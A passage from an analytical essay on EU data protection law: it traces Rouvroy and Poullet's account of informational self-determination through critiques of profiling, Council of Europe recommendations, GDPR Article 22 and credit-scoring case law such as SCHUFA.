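Rouvroy and Poullet welcomed the wider reach of Article 8 of the Charter, which covered areas such as police cooperation. Courts could also strike down laws that conflicted with it. But Rouvroy and Poullet feared that a separate right to data protection would come to look like an end in itself. They also worried that people in a culture that prizes ownership might take the right to mean that their immediate preferences about their data should always prevail, including a preference to sell it.

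The legal scholar Orla Lynskey defended a separate right to data protection in *Deconstructing Data Protection* (2014). She agreed, in a passage Mahieu quotes, that the EU had not adequately justified this right, but she argued that it gives people more rights over more kinds of data than privacy does. In her view, this extra control helps people develop their personalities and reduces the advantage organisations have when they know more than individuals do. Both are reasons to value data protection as a means, so her defence shows that a right can be separate without being an end in itself. This answers the more general part of Rouvroy and Poullet's worry.

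Albers reports that the Court of Justice has since confirmed, in *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), that Article 8 is distinct from the right to private life, and said that it has no equivalent in the European Convention on Human Rights. But she finds that the court has said little about what Article 8 protects. If it covers any processing of personal data, it could grow into a "super-fundamental right" with no clear limits as more and more of life produces such data.

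Albers proposes treating data protection as a bundle of interests on two levels. At the basic level, legislators must ensure that organisations do not process personal data without limits or in secret, and that people can learn about the processing and influence it. At the second level, more specific rights apply once these rules have made the purpose and risks of a particular use clear. For example, if the police keep a database of protesters, the basic rules require them to state its purpose and limit what they store. It is then possible to judge whether the database deters people from protesting, and so whether it violates freedom of assembly.

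Albers shares several of Rouvroy and Poullet's conclusions. She rejects ownership of data, treats individual decisions as only one way of protecting people, and wants a law that can keep adapting. She also has a good answer to their fear that a separate right to data protection would make the law rigid. She thinks such a right makes adaptation easier, because Article 8 requires protection without prescribing a fixed model.

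She disagrees with Rouvroy and Poullet about purely instrumental accounts, which value data protection only as a means to other freedoms and which she considers misleading. Data protection has to begin before anyone can tell which other freedom is at risk, so lawyers cannot derive all its rules from those freedoms. Rouvroy and Poullet could accept this, since a tool can have rules of its own and still be valuable only for what it achieves. They also worry that relying on consent leads to weak protection. Article 8 still names consent as a basis for processing, and whether their worry is borne out depends on how strictly courts test consent.

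### The right to see one's data

Rouvroy and Poullet explain the right of access, which Article 8 also guarantees, as a way of giving people better control over their data. Mahieu calls their account of the link to self-determination "quite general" and doubts that theories of this kind explain the right. In the census decision, the German court connected access with a different article of the Basic Law, 19(4), which guarantees that people can go to court when the state violates their rights.

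Mahieu finds better explanations in two older books. In *Databanks in a Free Society* (1972), Westin and Michael Baker argued that due process requires letting people see and challenge the records that others use to judge them. They described the case of Mrs Tarver, a welfare recipient whose caseworker had written a report accusing her of child abuse. A juvenile court cleared her, but the welfare department refused to show her the file, so she could not correct it before other officials used it. The Italian lawyer Stefano Rodotà argued in 1973 that people could use access collectively to bring powerful institutions under democratic control. He later helped draft the Charter and proposed the amendment that added the right of access.

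Due process explains Mrs Tarver's case better than self-development does, because she needed to correct an accusation regardless of what she wanted to do with her life. Rodotà's argument is closer to that of Rouvroy and Poullet, who also say that data protection should reduce the power organisations have over the people whose data they hold.

Self-development still explains some uses of the right directly. Rouvroy and Poullet cite *Odièvre v. France* (2003), in which the European Court of Human Rights recognised that people have a vital interest in learning the truth about important aspects of their identity. A person looking for their origins may need the file to understand who they are, even if they have no decision to challenge or institution to hold to account.

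## How the essay was used in debates on profiling and algorithmic governance

Rouvroy and Poullet bring up profiling mainly to show why a decision about census forms still mattered 24 years later. They list surveillance cameras, data mining, radio tags on goods and "ambient intelligence", meaning surroundings with sensors and computers that respond to whoever is there. They use the term "normative technologies" for systems that constantly observe people and make automatic decisions about them, which suggests that these systems can direct behaviour much as rules do. In a footnote on the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, they add that modern power works more through offers and incentives than through constraint.

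Rouvroy and Poullet promise a fuller discussion of ambient intelligence, but the essay contains none, and their footnotes refer readers to an article Rouvroy published in 2008. In the following years, Rouvroy developed the subject as a philosophical critique, while Poullet worked on legal texts for the Council of Europe.

### Rouvroy and algorithmic governmentality

Michel Foucault used the word "governmentality" for the many ways of steering people's conduct, of which laws are only one. Rouvroy and Berns (2013), in *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation*, apply it to large-scale data analysis. By "algorithmic governmentality" they mean collecting and analysing masses of data automatically in order to model, anticipate and influence what people may do. They describe three stages, which in practice run together:

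1. Collection: governments, companies and researchers store data by default, often before they know what they will use it for. People leave traces more than they hand over information, and each trace seems too trivial to withhold.
2. Correlation: software looks for patterns in the data without starting from a hypothesis. Nobody needs to know why two things go together.
3. Action: an organisation matches a person to a profile and acts on the prediction, for instance when it sets an insurance premium. It can also change the person's surroundings so that unwanted behaviour becomes less likely, without forbidding anything.

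Rouvroy and Berns's main example is a flight from Brussels to Pisa. A customer finds a ticket for €180, looks elsewhere for half an hour, and returns to find it at €230. The airline's system has classed the customer as a "captive traveller" who needs the ticket, and has raised the price to prompt a hasty purchase. On another computer, the price is still €180. They do not name the airline or report any measurements, so the example illustrates the mechanism but does not show how common it is.

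Their account creates a difficulty for the 2009 essay, which calls control over one's own data a necessary condition of a self-determined life. A profile comes mostly from other people's data, so someone who has disclosed almost nothing can still match it through a single visible feature, such as a postcode or a type of phone. A shop that rearranges its shelves in response to a pattern can steer a new customer without holding any data on them. Refusing consent protects neither person, because the pattern already exists without their data.

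The harm also differs from the one the Federal Constitutional Court described in 1983, which was that people hold back because somebody may be recording them. According to Rouvroy and Berns, algorithmic government bypasses people's capacity for reflection, and people never get asked to explain who they are or what they might become. The airline customer feels no fear and buys the ticket before thinking about it.

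This challenges the essay's choice of legal tools more than its account of their purpose. If the law aims to keep people able to reflect and choose, a system that profits from preventing reflection is an obvious target, whoever supplied the data. Rouvroy and Poullet had also said that control over one's data was not enough, but they offered little guidance on what else the law should provide when the relevant data belong to strangers.

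Rouvroy and Berns reject both the idea that personalisation puts the individual at the centre and the idea that it abolishes the individual. They do not claim that people have become puppets. They ask decision-makers to keep doubting correlations, to distinguish them from causes and not to act on them alone, though they do not object to correlations as such. This caution matters most in screening for fraud or terrorism, where the aim is to miss no real offender. They argue that a false alarm never counts as a failure in such a system, however many innocent people it flags.

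### Poullet's work for the Council of Europe

An earlier version of the three stages appeared in a January 2008 expert report for the Council of Europe, which Poullet and Rouvroy wrote with three others before the essay was published. *Application of Convention 108 to the profiling mechanism* (Dinant, Lazaro and colleagues, 2008) divides profiling into storing observations, finding correlations and applying them to a particular person. Convention 108, the organisation's 1981 data protection treaty, covers only information about identifiable people. The report concentrates on profiling that uses anonymous data in its first two stages, where the treaty's protection was uncertain.

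One of the experts' examples is a shop that films customers' lips as they try on lipsticks. The film doesn't identify anyone by itself, but each tube carries a radio tag with a serial number. When a customer pays for a tube, the shop can link the film to a name and perhaps infer the customer's sex or ethnic origin. The experts warned that automated decisions tend to reduce people to their profiles, which they compared to profile drawings that show only one side of a face. They called for special protection against profiling and drafted a recommendation.

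In November 2010, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, adopted a non-binding recommendation on profiling. The committee recommended that organisations tell people that they were being profiled, why and by what logic, and that they regularly re-examine their data and statistical inferences.

Poullet returned to the subject with the computer scientist Benoît Frenay in *Profiling and Convention 108+* (final version, 2020), a report for the Council of Europe on profiling under its modernised data protection treaty. They considered the Council's 2010 recommendation on profiling ahead of its time but written for simpler and more transparent systems. They proposed wider duties to inform people, a right to have decisions based on profiling explained and to challenge them, and a compulsory assessment of high-risk profiling. They also argued that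 manipulation, stigma and discrimination harm groups as well as individuals, and affect democracy.

The Committee of Ministers replaced its earlier text in November 2021. In its announcement, *Profiling should not harm human rights nor democratic societies*, the Council of Europe warned that profiling puts people into predetermined categories, often without their knowledge. The new definition of profiling, as quoted by the legal news site JD Supra, expressly includes machine learning but still refers to the processing of "personal data", so the problem of anonymous data that the experts had raised in 2008 remained at least partly open.

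In 2009, Rouvroy and Poullet saw both advantages and dangers in giving data protection the status of a fundamental right. Ten years later, in a talk published as *Data protection or privacy?* (Poullet, 2021), Poullet said that it should not have that status. He repeated the essay's central claim that data protection is a tool for self-development, and told his audience of data protection specialists that the future needed more privacy and "perhaps less data Protection".

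His reason was that data protection law focuses on each person's relationship to their own data. He called consent an illusion in most cases and suggested that consumer associations should negotiate with online services before the services ask individuals to agree. He also wanted organisations to consider the public interest and the effects on other people when they assess the risks of a system.

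### What the law can do about a credit score

Credit scoring shows how much people can achieve by controlling their own data. Dinant and colleagues imagine a bank that finds a statistical link between long stays abroad and missed loan repayments. Suppose 4 per cent of all its customers miss repayments, but 8 per cent of those who recently spent a year abroad do. If the bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 6 per cent, it will turn away an applicant who has just returned from a year in Canada, although 92 per cent of people in that group miss no repayments.

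The applicant has the right to find out that the bank has recorded the stay, and to have the record corrected if she was away for only two months. She may also be able to have old entries deleted. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, could not keep records of people's discharge from debt for longer than the public insolvency register did. The register deleted them after six months, while SCHUFA had kept them for three years.

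But if the stay in Canada really lasted a year, there is nothing to correct. The 8 per cent figure comes from other customers' data, which she has no right to change. She can refuse to tell the bank where she has lived, but it will then probably refuse the loan.

Article 22 of the GDPR addresses decisions rather than data, giving people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) trace the rule to the idea that nobody should be treated as a mere object. They conclude that the exceptions have turned it into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed.

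The Court of Justice strengthened the rule in another judgment of December 2023, *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It argued that it had only supplied information and the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have to answer for the result, because the lender usually cannot explain the score and the agency would fall outside the rule. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

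When a contract or consent permits an automated decision, the person can give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. The applicant back from Canada could explain that she had been on a secondment and had never missed a payment. These rights give some weight to a person's own account, which Rouvroy and Poullet feared profiles were replacing. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach the result. If the company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

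These safeguards do not guarantee a different outcome. An employee may review the case and agree with the score, or the lender may give the score a little less weight so that Article 22 no longer applies. The rule also does not regulate the pattern itself.

Orwat and colleagues report that a Finnish tribunal took a more radical view. It prohibited a lender from relying on legally protected traits in automated credit decisions, and criticised the use of statistics about other people to judge an individual's creditworthiness. Taken literally, that criticism would make lending very difficult, because even a person's own repayment history is useful for prediction only if the lender knows how others with similar histories behaved. The tribunal's point is more convincing as an objection to using someone's sex or language in place of their financial record.

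In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would state when companies may take fully automated decisions, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it. The three exceptions and the right to human intervention would stay. The changes would make it easier for lenders to defend automated scoring and would weaken the part of the law that best answers Rouvroy and Berns's critique.

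The package would also narrow the definition of personal data. Information would not count as personal data for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if someone else could. In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged the EU's two legislators, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, not to adopt this change. Rouvroy and Berns had already complained that the EU rule on automated decisions applies only when personal data are used, while profiling can work with anonymous data. A narrower definition would leave more profiling outside the rule.

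### Harms to groups

If the bank's pattern is accurate, each refusal may look reasonable on its own, but people who have lived abroad still find it harder to borrow. No individual complaint covers that harm. Critics therefore argue that a law built around the individual has the wrong focus. Lazaro and Le Métayer trace the problem to a liberal view of privacy as the separation of the self from others, in which control means directing one's own life. This view underlies the ideas of data as property and of control as self-determination.

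Poullet's main example is the discount for drivers who accept sensors in their cars. He objects that it undermines the pooling of risk on which insurance depends. Rouvroy and Berns make the same point about premiums that follow each customer's risk in real time. An insurer could reply that careful drivers should not have to subsidise reckless ones. That argument is fair for driving, which people can change, but weaker for illness or living in a dangerous neighbourhood. In either case, the first customers to accept a discount should not decide how risk is shared.

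The criticism applies only partly to the 2009 essay, because its democratic justification of privacy is already collective. But the rights that Rouvroy and Poullet discuss in detail, such as access, correction and consent, are mostly individual.

It is harder to say who should act for a group that an algorithm has created. Members of a church or a trade union know that they belong to it, and discrimination law often protects them. People grouped by an algorithm because they spent a year abroad and own a certain type of phone do not know that they form a group, and have no association to negotiate for them. Poullet's proposal for collective bargaining therefore suits the users of a well-known service better than people in these hidden groups, for whom compulsory assessments and regulators with access to the system are more promising.

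Better anonymisation would not solve the problem, because a bank could train its model without learning any past customer's name and still refuse everyone who has lived in Canada. Orwat and colleagues criticise technical measures of privacy that reduce it to secrecy or anonymity. They distinguish two readings of informational self-determination, one based on control over data and the other on the free development of personality. The second, which is close to Rouvroy and Poullet's own, supports stricter rules for automated decisions because it concerns the options a system leaves people and whether they can influence the result.

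Protecting groups can conflict with protecting individuals. Many statistical tests of fairness compare error rates between groups, such as men and women. A scoring system could pass such a test and still ignore everything particular about an applicant. Orwat and colleagues therefore argue that society has to decide whether an automated system is acceptable in a given setting before anyone measures how fair it is.

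### What later writers took from the essay

Some later writers engage with the essay's argument, including Poullet in a 2019 talk and Mahieu in critical work on the right of access. Others use little more than its wording.

In *Beyond Our Behavior*, Greene and Shmueli (2020) want to derive principles for designing recommender systems from the values behind the GDPR. They use the essay mainly for its definition of informational self-determination, which they repeat word for word as "an individual's control over the data and information produced about him". They also quote the census decision in the essay's translation, including its mistaken reference to Article 1(2) of the Basic Law instead of Article 1(1).

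Greene and Shmueli call this control a "necessary precondition" of self-determination but leave out the essay's qualification that it is insufficient, which makes control look more powerful than Rouvroy and Poullet thought it was. They keep the connection with democracy, and suggest, without offering evidence, that letting users help design recommender systems could indirectly encourage political participation.

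Greene and Shmueli's own proposal is closer to the essay than the borrowed definition is. They observe that designers decide which clicks to record, what the clicks mean and which result the system should maximise, such as time spent on a site. A click may be a reflex that the user would not endorse on reflection. They therefore want recommendations to fit the story people tell about themselves, and want users to have a say in how systems interpret their data. This would let users exercise the reflexive capabilities that Rouvroy and Poullet wanted to protect, although it would do little for people whom a system judges by others' behaviour.

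Zuiderveen Borgesius's doctoral thesis on advertising based on people's online behaviour, *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2014), lists the essay in its bibliography. The thesis predates the GDPR, so its reappearance online in December 2025 is no sign of new interest in the essay. Like many scholars, Zuiderveen Borgesius also regards data protection as a means of protecting privacy and fairness, but agrees with De Hert and Gutwirth on how the rights to privacy and data protection relate. Rouvroy and Poullet had rejected De Hert and Gutwirth's distinction between opacity and transparency. The thesis concludes that the law should give people more control but also protect those who click "I agree" to everything, a practical conclusion closer to Rouvroy and Poullet's.

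### The right in later court decisions

Courts have meanwhile extended informational self-determination to new situations, but these rulings are not evidence of the essay's influence.

In February 2023 the German Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let the police analyse their stored data automatically. Hesse was already using a platform built on software from the American company Palantir. The police had collected the data earlier for other purposes. The Court held that analysing it was a further interference with the right to informational self-determination, because linking separate databases can produce new knowledge about a person.

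The severity of the interference depends on the kind and amount of data and on the method of analysis. The Court was particularly concerned about self-learning systems, whose workings may be hard to follow, and about people who come under suspicion only because the software has connected them to someone else. It found that both laws allowed far-reaching analysis without requiring a sufficiently specific danger. It struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to rewrite its own. The Court did not forbid automated analysis, but it applied its 1983 concern about combining data to a technique that closely resembles the second stage of profiling.

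In October 2023 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights recognised informational self-determination as a right in itself under the American Convention on Human Rights. It derived the right from the Convention's guarantees of privacy and access to information. The case concerned the José Alvear Restrepo Lawyers' Collective, a Colombian group that represents victims of human rights abuses. State intelligence services had spied on its members for years, and the authorities had then denied them effective access to the files. The court held that people are entitled to know what data public bodies hold on them and to have it corrected or, in some circumstances, deleted. It also held that any national security restrictions on these rights must be lawful and proportionate.
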